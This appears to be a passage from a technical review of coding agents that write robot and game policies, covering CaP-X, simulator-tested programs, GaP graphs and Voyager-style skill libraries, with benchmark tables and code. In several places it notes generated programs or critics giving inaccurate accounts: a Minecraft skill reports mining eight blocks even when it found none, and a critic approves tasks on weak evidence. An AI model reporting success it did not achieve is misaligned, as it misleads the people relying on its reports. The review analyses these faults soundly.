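M2 adds the current camera image, which lowered success compared with M1. M3 gave the best results of the three. It replaces the image with text from a separate vision-language model. On the first turn, this model describes the scene and the details that matter for the task. After each later turn, it compares the previous image with the current one and reports what changed and whether the task is complete.

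Fu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble using a raw image while writing a program because they rarely train on code and images of physical work together. The experiment did not test this hypothesis directly. M3 differs from M2's raw image in more than format, because it also compares two images and gives a verdict on completion. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote all the descriptions, so weaker coding models got help from a stronger one. A cleaner test would give the coding model both images and ask it the same questions. However, these differences don't explain why adding the raw image gave worse results than using no image at all, and the hypothesis remains a plausible explanation for that.

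The better feedback makes trials longer. In 20 cube-stacking trials with Gemini 3 Pro, the average trial lasted 20 seconds in S2, 61 seconds in M1 and 114 seconds in M3.

For Gemini 3 Pro, feedback made up for the loss of high-level primitives. With low-level primitives and text descriptions as feedback (M4), the model did better than with high-level primitives and a single turn (S2), and it could match its performance with high-level primitives and the same feedback (M3). A builder without good high-level primitives can get some of their benefit from extra turns, if the task allows time for them.

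### CaP-Agent0

Fu and colleagues combined these findings in an agent called CaP-Agent0, which works with low-level primitives. It gets text descriptions after each turn and can call nine helper functions that a model collected from earlier successful programs. At each turn, it gathers nine candidate programs, and one model merges them into the program that runs. In the version with several models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each write three of the candidates. The candidates also vote on whether the task is finished.

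The merged programs tended to include fallbacks from the start, whereas a single model more often added a fallback only after the failure it was meant to prevent, and so needed more turns.

| Task | CaP-Agent0, successes in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 97 |
| Stack cubes | 98 |
| Wipe up a spill | 100 |
| Restack cubes | 89 |
| Lift with two arms | 74 |
| Hand over between arms | 20 |
| Insert a peg | 0 |

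CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. It averaged 68.3%, about 20 points below them, mostly because of the handover and peg tasks. It had an advantage over the human-written programs because it could look at the outcome and write new code during the trial.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that generated programs are brittle when a task involves contact and needs continuous feedback, which fits the zero on peg insertion. If a function returns only after the arm has moved, the code can't correct the peg as it touches the rim. But the primitives can't be the whole explanation, because the human programs must have inserted the peg at least some of the time. Their average was above 85.7%, the highest possible with a zero on one of seven equally weighted tasks.

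Fu and colleagues propose leaving such movements to a trained vision-language-action model while the coding agent manages the overall task. *ENPIRE*, a later project, reports 99% success on delicate real-world tasks such as cutting a zip tie, but its coding agents could also train neural networks.

One of the agent's programs shows how a check can itself cause a failure. After an attempt to lift a red cube, the code looks at the cube's height and tries again if it is too low. In outline, it does this:

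```
masks = segment_sam3_text_prompt(rgb, "red cube")
is_lifted = False
if masks:
    is_lifted = mean_height(masks) > 0.15   # metres; the table is at about 0
if not is_lifted:
    open_gripper()
    # move clear, look again, plan a new grasp and lift
```

Here "mean_height" stands for about thirty lines of geometry. The program handles a missed grasp well because it takes a new image before the second attempt. But if the gripper hides the cube from the camera, "masks" is empty, the program treats the grasp as failed, and the robot drops a cube it was holding. The code moves the arm out of the camera's way and takes another image only after opening the gripper. A safer version would move the arm away and measure the cube's height again before opening the gripper.

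Fu and colleagues found that the agent sometimes misjudged whether it had finished. They tried a stricter prompt that told the model to treat missing evidence as failure, but the average fell to 65.4%.

### Tests in larger and altered scenes

On BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of simulated household activities, a wheeled humanoid robot had to find and pick up a radio on a table in one task and a soda can on the floor in the other. The object could be out of view at the start. Each method had 25 trials per task.

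| Task | Human program | Single-turn model (S3) | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the radio | 36% | 24% | 56% |
| Pick up the soda can | 72% | 32% | 72% |

CaP-Agent0 succeeded 14 times with the radio, against 9 for the human program, a difference that could easily be chance. Its lead over the single-turn model with the can, 18 successes against 8, is less likely to be chance. The failures were also of a kind that feedback can fix. The robot often drove so close to the radio that it lost sight of it, and the agent moved the robot to a better viewpoint. When the hand knocked over the can, the agent planned a new grasp for the can's new position.

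LIBERO-PRO tests how well robot policies handle altered versions of familiar tasks. Fu and colleagues used 30 of its tasks, with 50 trials each, and changed either the positions of the objects or the instruction. For example, "put the moka pot on the stove" became "put the frypan on the stove". They compared CaP-Agent0 with three vision-language-action models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. OpenVLA and π0 scored at or near zero throughout. The table gives the results for π0.5 in percent.

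| Task set | Change | π0.5 | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Positions | 17 | 22 |
| Objects | Instruction | 1 | 18 |
| Goals | Positions | 38 | 26 |
| Goals | Instruction | 0 | 17 |
| Spatial relations | Positions | 20 | 12 |
| Spatial relations | Instruction | 1 | 14 |

CaP-Agent0 followed changed instructions far better than π0.5, which was trained on different instructions. When positions changed, π0.5 did better in two of the three sets. Both systems usually failed, and CaP-Agent0's scores ranged only from 12% to 26%.

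π0.5 and CaP-Agent0 also fail differently. In the goal set with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded in 88% to 98% of trials on four tasks and never on the other six. CaP-Agent0 completed eight of the ten tasks at least once, but none in more than 66% of trials.

Fu and colleagues trace the agent's failures to its primitives. A search for the can of alphabet soup often returned the can of tomato sauce. The camera was not pointed straight down, so the planner proposed many slanted grasps. The low-level movement functions did not plan around obstacles, so the arm knocked over other objects. A better model could work around some of these problems, but it would still depend on what the functions return.

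### Training a model on the outcomes

The models discussed so far were general-purpose and had not been trained for the benchmark. Fu and colleagues also trained a small model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, using a method they call CaP-RL. The model writes several programs for a task, the simulator scores them, and training makes programs like the higher-scoring ones more likely. They ran 50 rounds of training for each of three tasks.

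Training used the high-level functions and exact positions of S1. With camera-based perception during training, a correct program could fail because of a bad position estimate, and the model would then learn to avoid good code. The simulated results below come from tests that used camera-based perception and 100 trials per task. The tests on a real Franka arm used 25 trials per task.

| Task | Before training | After training | Human program |
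|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, simulated | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stack cubes, simulated | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Wipe up a spill, simulated | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Lift a cube, real arm | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Stack cubes, real arm | 12% | 76% | 84% |

On the real arm, successful lifts rose from 6 of 25 to 21 of 25. The skill carried over because the program calls the same functions in simulation and on the real arm, and the perception functions, not the model, handle the difference between simulated and real images. CaP-RL is therefore good evidence for high-level primitives, but it doesn't show whether a small model could learn to write the low-level code.

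In the stacking programs that Fu and colleagues print, training corrected the order of the steps and the geometry. Before training, the program moved the empty hand above the green cube and opened the gripper, without ever picking up the red one. Afterwards, it grasped the red cube first and replaced the fixed 5 cm stacking height with one calculated from the sizes of both cubes. But the new program still reads the scene only before the first movement and never checks the grasp.

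### Choosing a level

A builder can choose different levels for different functions. On a real two-armed robot, the AgiBot G1, Fu and colleagues let the code segment images and pick points itself, but had it move the hand with a single "goto_pose" call, which also accepts a force limit. They also included functions for converting rotations, because models without them nearly always wrote their own and sometimes made mistakes. This division is sensible because the model gains nothing by rewriting conversions, which have one right answer, whereas the best way to find an object varies with the scene.

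| Functions | What they buy | What they hide | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level, exact positions (simulation only) | A direct test of the steps and their order | All perception errors | The program skips a step or does it too early |
| High-level, camera-based | Short programs that even a small model can learn to write | Which pixels and which grasp the function chose | A call returns normally, but with a wrong value |
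| Low-level | A choice of grasps, with the program's own checks and fallbacks | The motor loop, and contact during a movement | The program crashes, or it runs to the end and the arm goes to the wrong place |

The levels are also useful for finding faults. If a program fails with camera-based perception but works when the simulator supplies exact positions, the fault lies in the perception or in how the program handles perception errors. If it fails in both cases, the cause is more likely to be the program's steps or the movement functions. The code that Fu and colleagues released makes these comparisons easy, because a configuration file sets up each test and a full single-turn run takes about three minutes.

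A primitive's return value can matter as much as its level of abstraction. If "close_gripper" returned the distance between the fingers when they stopped, a program could distinguish a 5 cm cube from an empty hand without taking another image. The program that dropped its cube could have used that number when the camera detected nothing.

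## Writing and testing a policy program in simulation

In the single-turn tests of CaP-X, the models had to write a program without running it, while the engineers they were compared with had hours or weeks to debug theirs. Like the engineers, a coding agent with a simulator can test and correct its program before anyone relies on it.

A robot running a program written in advance also doesn't have to wait for the model. *SimEX* (2026) compares this approach with having the same model choose every action during the run. Writing the program took one model call of about 30 seconds per task. Choosing actions during the run took about 30 calls per run, and the robot waited 40 minutes for the replies, over 50 times as long as it spent moving.

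### From task description to frozen program

Merler and colleagues tested this approach on 28 simulated environments with three ready-made coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, and Codex running GPT-6 Astra. Codex is now the name of OpenAI's coding agent.

The environments require task and motion planning, in which a robot must decide what to do with which object and also find movements that are physically possible. These decisions limit each other. For example, in one environment the robot presses buttons with a stick, and where it grips the stick determines which buttons it can reach. *KinDER* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) introduced 25 of the environments as a benchmark of physical reasoning. The other three come from PDDLStream, an established planning system.

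Each run went as follows:

1. The agent received a description of the task, the observations, the actions and the goal. The prompt also explained that the number of objects could vary and that the finished program would have 60 seconds per instance.
2. The agent probed the simulator by trying out actions, and could render the resulting states as images.
3. It wrote a program and saved a version before each test.
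4. It tested the program on arrangements of its own choosing, investigated failures and revised the code, within a budget of $20 in model usage.
5. The researchers froze the program and ran it on 100 instances that the agent had not seen, with no language model available.

The agents had much less to build on than in CaP-X. Their workspace contained Python and two numerical libraries, with no grasp planner, inverse kinematics solver or network access. The simulator ran on a server outside the workspace, so an agent could observe an action's effects but couldn't read the code that computed them.

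Merler and colleagues ran seven methods five times in each environment, which produced 980 programs and 98,000 test episodes. They drew the test instances at random and checked afterwards that no agent had used them during development.

### Results against planners and simpler methods

A hand-built planner was available for 16 of the environments. Engineers had given it the facts to track, the effects of each action, methods for proposing grasps and positions, and ready-made skills. The planner searches for a new plan for each instance, whereas an agent's program has to work for all instances.

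The other two baselines use Opus 5 but don't let it experiment freely as an agent would. In the one-shot method, the model writes a single program. In LLMGenPlan, a fixed procedure tests each program and returns an error message, an invalid action or an unsolved instance to the model, which then tries again. The success rates in the table are averages of the rates for the individual environments.

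| Method | Could read the simulator's code | 16 environments with a planner | All 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built planners | n/a | 47% | n/a |
| One-shot, Opus 5 | Yes | 10% | 7% |
| LLMGenPlan, Opus 5 | Yes | 36% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 56% | 51% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | No | 82% | 74% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | No | 95% | 86% |

Astra's programs beat the planner in 15 of the 16 environments, Opus's in 12 and Sol's in 9. When Merler and colleagues let the agents read the simulator's code as well, Opus's average over all 28 environments rose to 84% and Astra's to 95%.

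Claude Code reached 84% and LLMGenPlan 28% with the same model, source code and budget. Much of that gap probably comes from running experiments, but some may come from LLMGenPlan using Opus 5 with extended thinking switched off.

The agents may also have seen code from these benchmarks in training, since the companies don't disclose their training data. Merler and colleagues consider it unlikely that the agents simply recalled finished solutions, because the logs record long stretches of probing and revision, and the agents used strategies that the researchers had not seen in earlier work.

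The best program from a batch can matter more than the average. Astra had a higher mean score than Opus in 20 environments, but in 11 of those the best Opus program was at least as good as the best Astra program. On a task that involves putting cubes on a shelf, Opus programs scored from 0% to 100%. The weakest came from a run in which the agent never identified the correct shelf. A builder who has the resources should therefore run the agent several times, compare the programs on one set of new instances, and test the best one on another set.

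### What the agents learned from the simulator

In the shelf task, one Opus run replaced a missing tool by writing a model of the robot arm from its general knowledge. The simulator reported the positions of objects but not of the hand, so the agent had the arm hold a cube, moved it through several poses and used the cube's reported position to adjust six numbers in the model. This reduced the typical error on those measurements from 38.9 mm to 1.8 mm. The program then used the model to compute joint angles.

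Agents also looked for difficult cases. In one Opus run on the button task, the agent wrote a script that generated many arrangements and kept those where the stick was against a wall or the button was very high. The wall blocks a grip on the bottom of the stick, while a grip on the side leaves the high button out of reach. The successful program grips the side, pulls the stick away from the wall, lets go and grips it again from below. The agent might never have found that it needed the second grip if it had tested only typical arrangements.

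In some environments, the agents guessed the wrong goal. In a task that involved sorting cubes into bins, Astra's programs assigned the cubes by their order in the state data. This rule worked with four cubes but failed every time with twenty. With access to the source code, the programs could read the correct bin for each cube, and average success rose from 43% to 95%. A builder can easily avoid this kind of failure by writing a more exact task description.

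### Computation time and unsolved tasks

As the number of objects grew, the planners took longer and solved fewer instances, while the agents' programs stayed fast and kept a higher success rate. In the 14 environments with both a planner and several object counts, computation averaged 29 seconds per instance for the planners, 2.1 seconds for Opus's programs and 0.5 seconds for Astra's. These figures exclude the time spent writing the program, so a program saves time overall only if it runs many times.

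Merler and colleagues also measured the time per action in 15 environments where Opus and Astra had each produced a perfect program. Opus's programs averaged 11.7 milliseconds and Astra's averaged 1.3. Astra's tended to use a few stored joint positions or a direct formula, while Opus's more often searched through a large set of candidate movements. Programs written with access to the source code were slower, at 42 and 50 milliseconds, because many of them called the simulator's code while planning.

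The hardest family was Dynamic3D, in which the outcome depends on contact, speed and friction in three dimensions.

| Family | Sol | Opus | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, geometry only | 70% | 96% | 99% |
| 2D, with physics | 72% | 92% | 97% |
| 3D, geometry only | 56% | 90% | 93% |
| 3D, with physics | 20% | 45% | 65% |
| PDDLStream | 78% | 78% | nearly 100% |

The tasks that stayed mostly unsolved involve sweeping or pouring many small objects. On the simpler of two sweeping tasks, Astra averaged 3% and the other agents zero. On a 3D scooping and pouring task, Astra averaged 14%, Opus 9% and Sol zero. Access to source code raised Astra's averages on these two tasks to 44% and 42%, so missing information was only part of the difficulty.

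Some programs succeeded by avoiding the hard physics. The other sweeping task is to sweep cubes into a drawer. The best Astra program solved all 100 instances by picking up the cubes one by one, while the only one that swept them scored 15%.

### Motions computed once and decisions made again

All of these programs have the "get_action" interface of a policy, but they don't necessarily use the new state they receive at each step. A program could compute the whole movement in "reset" and return one stored action per call.

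Merler and colleagues describe some programs that tend to replay a motion and others that tend to make new decisions as they run, but they do not count how many there are of each. The best Astra program for 3D scooping and pouring skips the scoop and flips the whole tray over in mid-air. It cannot recover if it drops the tray, so at least that part of the program follows a fixed course.

The programs for an environment called Blocked do respond to failure. The robot has to fetch a block. One block is nearby but behind obstacles, and in 80 of the 100 test instances there is also an unobstructed one on a distant table. Opus's programs often kept trying for the near block and averaged 38% success. One Sol run added a rule that switches to the distant block after failed attempts. Success rose from 15% to 56%, and the program still solved every instance it had solved before. The final version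 solved all 80 instances with a distant block but only three of the other 20. One Astra program that had the fallback and could also grasp the near block reliably solved all 100 instances.

A complete program with this interface appears in *RoboCode*, a code repository by Tom Silver, one of the coauthors of Merler and colleagues. Claude Code wrote it for a small maze after reading the maze's source code, in 19 turns and at a cost of $0.36. Shortened, it looks like this:

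```
def reset(self, state, info):
    self.path = astar(state)            # shortest path; reads the walls once
    self.i = 0

def get_action(self, state):
    if self.path and self.i < len(self.path) - 1:
        step = difference(self.path[self.i + 1], state.agent)
        if step in MOVES:               # exactly one cell away
            self.i += 1
            return MOVES[step]
    return self.greedy(state)           # heads for the goal, ignores walls
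```

The program solved all ten test mazes by the shortest route. It plans only once, though it reads the agent's position on every call, as a controller would.

Suppose the goal is two cells above the agent, with a wall in the cell between. The path is right, up, up, left. If the first move fails, the agent stays where it was but the program still advances its counter, so the next cell on the path is diagonal to the agent. No single move leads there, so the program falls back on the greedy rule and sends the agent up into the wall. The agent stays in place, so every later call returns the same move and the agent remains stuck.

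The test mazes couldn't reveal this fault because every move in them worked. Recomputing the path from the current cell on each call would fix it, and the extra time hardly matters in a small maze. The scores in Merler and colleagues' study may also miss faults of this kind, because the study describes no disturbance during a run.

### GaP

An agent that can write any Python can call functions that don't exist or connect real ones wrongly. *GaP* (Graph-as-Policy; Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) restricts the form of the program to make such mistakes easier to catch. It is meant for robots that repeat one job, such as packing groceries, with varying objects and positions.

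A GaP program is a graph. Each node performs one operation, such as taking an image, finding an object or planning a movement, and declares the types of its inputs and outputs. Some edges carry data from one node to the next. Others carry a condition, so the robot can retry a grasp or take a different branch depending on a result. The nodes come from a library of 51 skills, which includes several of the perception and grasping models used in CaP-X.

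One language-model agent divides the task into segments, and other agents each write the part of the graph for one segment. The first agent joins the parts, and a checker confirms that the connections and data types match before anything runs.

*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) includes a prompt for writing such graphs, and a graph that follows it is a checkpoint program. The prompt contains instructions to give every part an exit for errors and to check whether the gripper closed on something before moving on. It also recommends a recovery step that opens the gripper and returns the arm to its home position, because this "beats a hang".

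GaP then improves the graph in simulation. It generates many instances of the task, runs the graph on all of them in parallel, and records the positions and contacts of the robot and objects before and after each node. The agents use these records to infer why runs failed, then edit the graph. They can change a node's settings, reconnect nodes, rewrite a small script or swap one skill for another. GaP rejects any edit that lowers the success rate or slows the robot on 100 new instances.

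The clearest evidence for this loop comes from a simulated popcorn task, in which the robot turns on a stove, places a pan on it and turns the stove off. The first graph succeeded in 33% of runs. Simulator feedback showed that the gripper wasn't touching the pan, so the agents replaced the grasping skill. They then changed the perception node to detect the pan's handle instead of the whole pan, and adjusted where the robot set the pan down. After ten rounds, the graph succeeded in 94% of runs. Each round took about 15 minutes, most of which was spent on simulation.

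The first graph already worked well enough on the simulated grocery tasks that Chen and colleagues did not use the loop to raise the success rate. The table gives success rates for picking one named item and putting it in a basket.

| Method | Original positions | Positions, target and basket all varied |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96% | 20% |
| MolmoAct2, another vision-language-action model | 97% | 20% |
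| MolmoAct2, after GaP moves the camera above the object | 70% | 66% |
| GaP | 95% | 97% |

A version of CaP-X scored 10% when everything was varied, but Chen and colleagues say this comparison isn't fair. CaP-X got only an image and an instruction, whereas GaP is designed for a known workspace and known objects.

Chen and colleagues used the loop to speed up these tasks. On the one-item task, it raised output from about 50 to 124 cycles per hour at the same success rate, partly by using a faster detector for the basket. In a simulated task with two arms washing crates, GaP succeeded in 143 of 150 trials, and a graph built by an expert succeeded in 148.

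When Chen and colleagues replaced the graph with plain Python written by a single model, success on the grocery tasks fell to zero. This failure may be due more to the model than to Python. GaP used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that wrote a graph for about one cent. The stronger agents in Merler and colleagues' study often did very well writing unrestricted Python, with up to $20 to spend on testing it. The graph format seems most useful when the model is weak or when someone has to inspect the result.

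The finished GaP graph runs without the agents that wrote it, but some of its perception nodes still send images to a vision-language model at run time. Chen and colleagues list these queries among the reasons GaP is still far too slow for industry.

In Chen and colleagues' physical trials, GaP completed 25 of 25 single-item orders and 18 of 20 popcorn runs, and inserted USB-C cables in 121 of 130 attempts. However, *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* reports that GaP completed none in a later comparison on other tasks. In the cable trials, force feedback came from four ready-made functions, one of which pushes the plug at a grid of points until it moves in. Small failure rates add up over a longer job. When the robot had to fill seven ports in ascending order, 32 of 35 insertions worked, but only two of the five full sequences did.

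### Game policies that run without the model

Games test whether a written program can keep up with an environment that keeps changing while the program runs. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled example, with 170 tasks from 34 computer games. The program saw only the screen, so it had to find objects such as a snake, a ball or an obstacle in the pixels.

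The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B wrote the programs. It could submit up to eight versions per run, and each played for at most 60 seconds. Between versions, the model inspected screenshots, inputs and error messages and revised the code. For each 200-millisecond step, the program received the latest image and its own stored variables and returned one action. A program for the number puzzle 2048 took about 5.5 milliseconds to return an action.

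The baseline was RTC-2B, a small model that Qiu and colleagues trained to play the game directly. It plans a few seconds of actions while the game carries out the previous ones. "Progress" is how far a player gets toward the goal, expressed as a fraction.

| Player | Tasks | Progress | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTC-2B, playing directly | 170 | 30.9% | 12.7% |
| Programs by Qwen3.8-27B | 170 | 47.8% | 27.8% |
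| Qwen3.8-27B, playing directly | 31 | 26.5% | 11.3% |
| Programs by Qwen3.8-27B | 31 | 32.3% | 14.5% |

The programs led in all five game categories, but the size of the lead is uncertain. A program's score is the best of up to eight versions, while a model playing directly had one longer attempt. On the 31 tasks where the same model both wrote programs and played directly, the 95% interval for the difference in progress runs from −1.6 to 13.2 points, which includes zero. Direct play may also improve with faster models, because many of its actions came too late.

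In a Snake task, a language model succeeded only after it changed its program's method. Its first program estimated the snake's speed in pixels and projected its path forward. The model adjusted the safety margins several times, but its first four versions ate 0, 0, 2 and 1 of the six apples required. Qiu and colleagues then let it inspect code from another run that tracked the snake on a grid. The model adopted that approach and added a search for a path to the apple, and its next version ate all six.

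Across all tasks, though, the best of four independent runs averaged 65.2% progress, compared with 59.8% for teams of four that reviewed each other's code halfway through.

Jiayi Weng's *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026) contains a particularly clear contrast between deciding again and replaying. Weng had Codex, running GPT-5.4, write programs for Atari games. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and the program recalculates where the ball will come down at every step:

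```
steps = (paddle_y - ball_y) / vy          # steps until the ball reaches the paddle
target = reflect(ball_x + vx * steps)     # landing point, after any bounce
```

If the ball is 60 pixels above the paddle and moves 3 pixels down and 2 pixels right per step, it will land 40 pixels further right after 20 steps. An early version of the program stopped scoring at 387 points because it kept returning the ball along the same path, without hitting any new bricks. Codex reviewed a replay and added a rule that shifts the landing point when the score hasn't changed for a long time. Further revisions raised the score to the maximum of 864.

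In Montezuma's Revenge, the best program scored 400 points by replaying a route of 86 stored action sequences. The route worked for one particular start of the game, and Weng warns against reading it as a general policy. This program and the Breakout program both run without a model and score respectably, but only the Breakout program would respond sensibly if the game changed partway through.

For text games, *AutoHarness* (2026) reports similar savings on a smaller scale. Programs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for 16 one-player games cost almost nothing to run. Compared with GPT-5.2 reasoning at length on every move, they did better in three games, equally well in eight and worse in five.

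### What the simulator supplied

Merler and colleagues' programs received the exact position, shape and speed of every object, so the study does not show how well they would perform with uncertain perception. Qiu and colleagues' game programs used images, but game screens are less noisy than camera images, and the programs still did not reach the goal in most runs.

The agents also developed their programs in the same simulator that later tested them, so errors in its friction or contact model could not lower their scores. A trick such as flipping a tray in mid-air depends on details of the simulated physics that a real robot may not reproduce. GaP narrows this gap between simulation and reality by assuming a fixed workspace and supplied, accurate 3D models of the objects.

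A robot simulator needs to be accurate in the situations that the finished program will bring about, which may be rare in random tests. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examines the same problem in games, using simulators that a language model wrote and that a search algorithm then used to choose moves. The usual check compares the simulator's predictions with the real game during random play. A simulator can pass this check and still produce a losing player, because a rule that seldom comes up in random play has little effect on the accuracy score but can decide a game.

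Finally, a simulator can reset a scene on command. GaP's rule of testing every edit on 100 fresh instances is practical only because of this. A single pick-and-place took GaP 67 seconds on the physical robot, so 100 would take almost two hours and ten rounds of edits about 19 hours, not counting the time a person would need to put the objects back.

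## Storing programs as reusable skills

A skill library stores programs that worked before so that later programs can call or adapt them. An agent then doesn't have to rediscover the same grasp or search routine for every task, which matters because tests that take minutes in a simulator can take hours on a physical robot. An influential early example is Voyager, a 2023 system that plays Minecraft. Guanzhi Wang and Linxi Fan, who worked on Voyager, later worked on both CaP-X and ASPIRE.

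### How Voyager fills its library

Minecraft has no fixed goal. Players gather materials and craft tools, which give them access to rarer materials. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play by writing JavaScript for Mineflayer, a software library that controls a game character through function calls. The model received exact information as text, such as the character's inventory and the names of nearby blocks, rather than images of the screen.

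Each task goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task, based on the character's state and on which tasks have succeeded or failed so far.
2. The harness retrieves five stored skills and adds their code to the prompt.
3. GPT-4 writes a function, and the harness runs it in the game.
4. The harness collects error messages, the character's new state and messages from the game functions, such as "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks".
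5. A second GPT-4 call, the critic, reads the task and the new state, and judges whether the task is complete. If not, it suggests what to do.
6. GPT-4 revises the code with this feedback. After four failed rounds, the harness moves on to another task.
7. If the critic approves, GPT-3.5 describes the function in up to six sentences. An embedding model converts the description into a vector, a list of numbers that is close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. The library stores the code under this vector.

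To retrieve skills for a new task, the harness first has GPT-3.5 write a general suggestion for solving it. The harness then combines the suggestion with feedback from the game, converts the text into a vector and picks the five skills with the closest vectors.

### One skill from first draft to reuse

The examples in Voyager's prompts are enough to reconstruct how it develops one skill, crafting a wooden pickaxe. After an early attempt, the character has a crafting table, six planks and four sticks, but no pickaxe. The critic marks the task as failed and returns feedback that a pickaxe takes three planks and two sticks. The next draft of the program needs one more call, `craftItem(bot, "wooden_pickaxe", 1)`. Once the pickaxe is in the inventory, the critic marks the task as successful and Voyager stores the function in its library as `craftWoodenPickaxe`.

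A later program for mining cobblestone calls it. With shortened helper names, that program is:

```
async function mineCobblestone(bot) {
  let pickaxe = findItem("wooden_pickaxe");     // reads the inventory
  if (!pickaxe) {
    await craftWoodenPickaxe(bot);              // the stored skill
    pickaxe = findItem("wooden_pickaxe");       // reads it again
  }
  if (pickaxe) {
    await bot.equip(pickaxe, "hand");
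    await exploreUntil(bot, direction, 60, seesStone);
    await mineBlock(bot, "stone", 8);
    bot.chat("Successfully mined 8 cobblestone blocks.");
  }
}
```

The word "await" makes the program wait for a call to finish. *OpenKAGE* (2026), which describes Minecraft agents that share verified skills with each other, warns that a call made without "await" keeps acting on the world after the agent has moved on.

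This checkpoint program doesn't check the result of `exploreUntil`, which stops searching after 60 seconds. If there is no stone nearby, `mineBlock` collects nothing, but the program still reports eight blocks. The problem isn't clear from the stored description, which describes exploring "until finding a stone block" and doesn't mention the time limit.

### Which feedback needed the model

Much of Voyager's feedback runs without a model call, either in the stored program or in the functions of the game interface.

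| Event | Response | New model call |
|---|---|---|
| No stone is in range | `exploreUntil` keeps moving and checks every second | No |
| A fish bites | `bot.fish` stops by itself | No |
| The pickaxe is missing | The stored program crafts one | No |
| Something interrupts fishing | The stored fishing skill tries again | No |
| An unhandled error stops the program | GPT-4 revises the code | Yes |
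| The program ends | The critic checks the task | Yes |

Other functions barely use feedback. The version of `smeltItem` shown in the prompt waits a fixed 12 seconds for each item, so smelting five pieces of iron takes a minute, and nothing in that code would respond to an attacking monster. Such gaps mattered less in the test setup because a character that died came back to life nearby with its inventory intact.

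### What the library added in 2023

In tests by Wang and colleagues, Voyager found 63 different items within 160 rounds of code generation, 3.3 times as many as the other agents. It took 21 rounds on average to make iron tools, compared with 29 without its skill library and 135 for AutoGPT, an agent that divides a goal into subgoals. Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three runs, and no other version or agent made one.

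To test transfer, Wang and colleagues emptied the character's inventory and started a new world with four new tasks. The table gives the average number of rounds, with successful runs out of three in brackets. Each run was limited to 50 rounds.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 19 (3) | 18 (3) | 21 (3) | 18 (3) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2) | 30 (3) | 27 (3) | 26 (3) |
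| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1) | 30 (1) | none | 30 (2) |
| AutoGPT | none | none | none | none |

Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 runs without its library, so the stored skills mainly saved time in these runs. AutoGPT benefited more from the library but still failed in most runs.

Without the library, Voyager's progress levelled off in the later stages. Proposing tasks in random order reduced the number of items found by 93%, and removing the critic reduced it by 73%. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did.

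### How a stored skill goes wrong

One of the stored skills that Wang and colleagues print has a bug. It turns a log into planks, and in outline it does this:

```
const log = logNames.find(name => count(name) > 0);   // reads the inventory
if (!log) {
  await mineWoodLog(bot);                             // "log" is still undefined
}
const plank = plankNames[logNames.indexOf(log)];      // undefined too
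await craftItem(bot, plank, 1);
```

If the character has no logs, the program mines one but never updates the variable, so `craftItem` receives no item name and fails. A second call works because the inventory now contains a log, so a retry in the same world can hide the bug. To catch it, the harness would have to rerun the skill from an empty inventory before storing it.

The critic can also approve a program that did nothing. It is instructed to treat a full hunger bar as proof that the character ate, and rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that it killed a zombie. But the bar may already have been full, and the flesh may be left over from an earlier fight. The critic can wrongly reject a working skill too, which keeps it out of the library. Wang and colleagues report that the critic sometimes failed to recognise spider string as evidence of a defeated spider.

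Retrieval is a separate source of error. In 309 tests, the right skill ranked first 80.2% of the time and in the top five 96.5% of the time. Giving GPT-4 five skills therefore avoids most retrieval errors, but a skill for the right task may still not suit the situation. For this reason, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends checking a skill's preconditions against the current state. For example, Voyager's program for smelting iron crafts a furnace if the inventory lacks one, but never checks for iron or coal.

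A skill library can make an agent worse. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites a benchmark where models' self-written skills lowered their success rate by 1.3 percentage points on average. Only one of five configurations improved. The survey attributes Voyager's better results to its narrower setting, where running the code provides an automatic check.

### Libraries that revise their skills

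Voyager adds skills but doesn't repair them. Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026), in *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, built PSN, a Minecraft agent that does. PSN stores each skill with its preconditions, its effects and the other skills it calls. When a task fails, a language model follows the record of calls to find which skill caused the failure, then edits that skill.

Repairing one task can break a skill that others rely on, so PSN edits reliable skills less often. Each skill has a value V, its success rate minus a penalty for having few runs. The probability of an edit is

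P = 0.9 · σ(5(0.6 − V)) + 0.1,

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A skill with V = 0 has a 96% chance of an edit, and one with V = 1 has a 21% chance. PSN also merges duplicate skills and moves shared steps into new ones. If success on three recent tasks then falls by more than 20%, it undoes the change.

Shi and colleagues ran Voyager's published code and PSN with the same model, GPT-5-mini. Both made iron tools in all six runs. Voyager made a diamond tool in two runs, while PSN made one in all six, taking 35 rounds on average. Without the repair step, PSN did not make a diamond tool in any of three runs. Repairs seem to matter most when a task depends on a long chain of earlier skills.

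*Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer to new worlds more directly, in Crafter, a simpler survival game inspired by Minecraft. Its agent, SpeedRunner, plays ten episodes at a time, then a coding agent analyses the records and adds, edits or deletes skills. It also hides helper functions from the model that plays, which keeps the list of choices short. But Voyager's library outgrew the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, and stopped changing.

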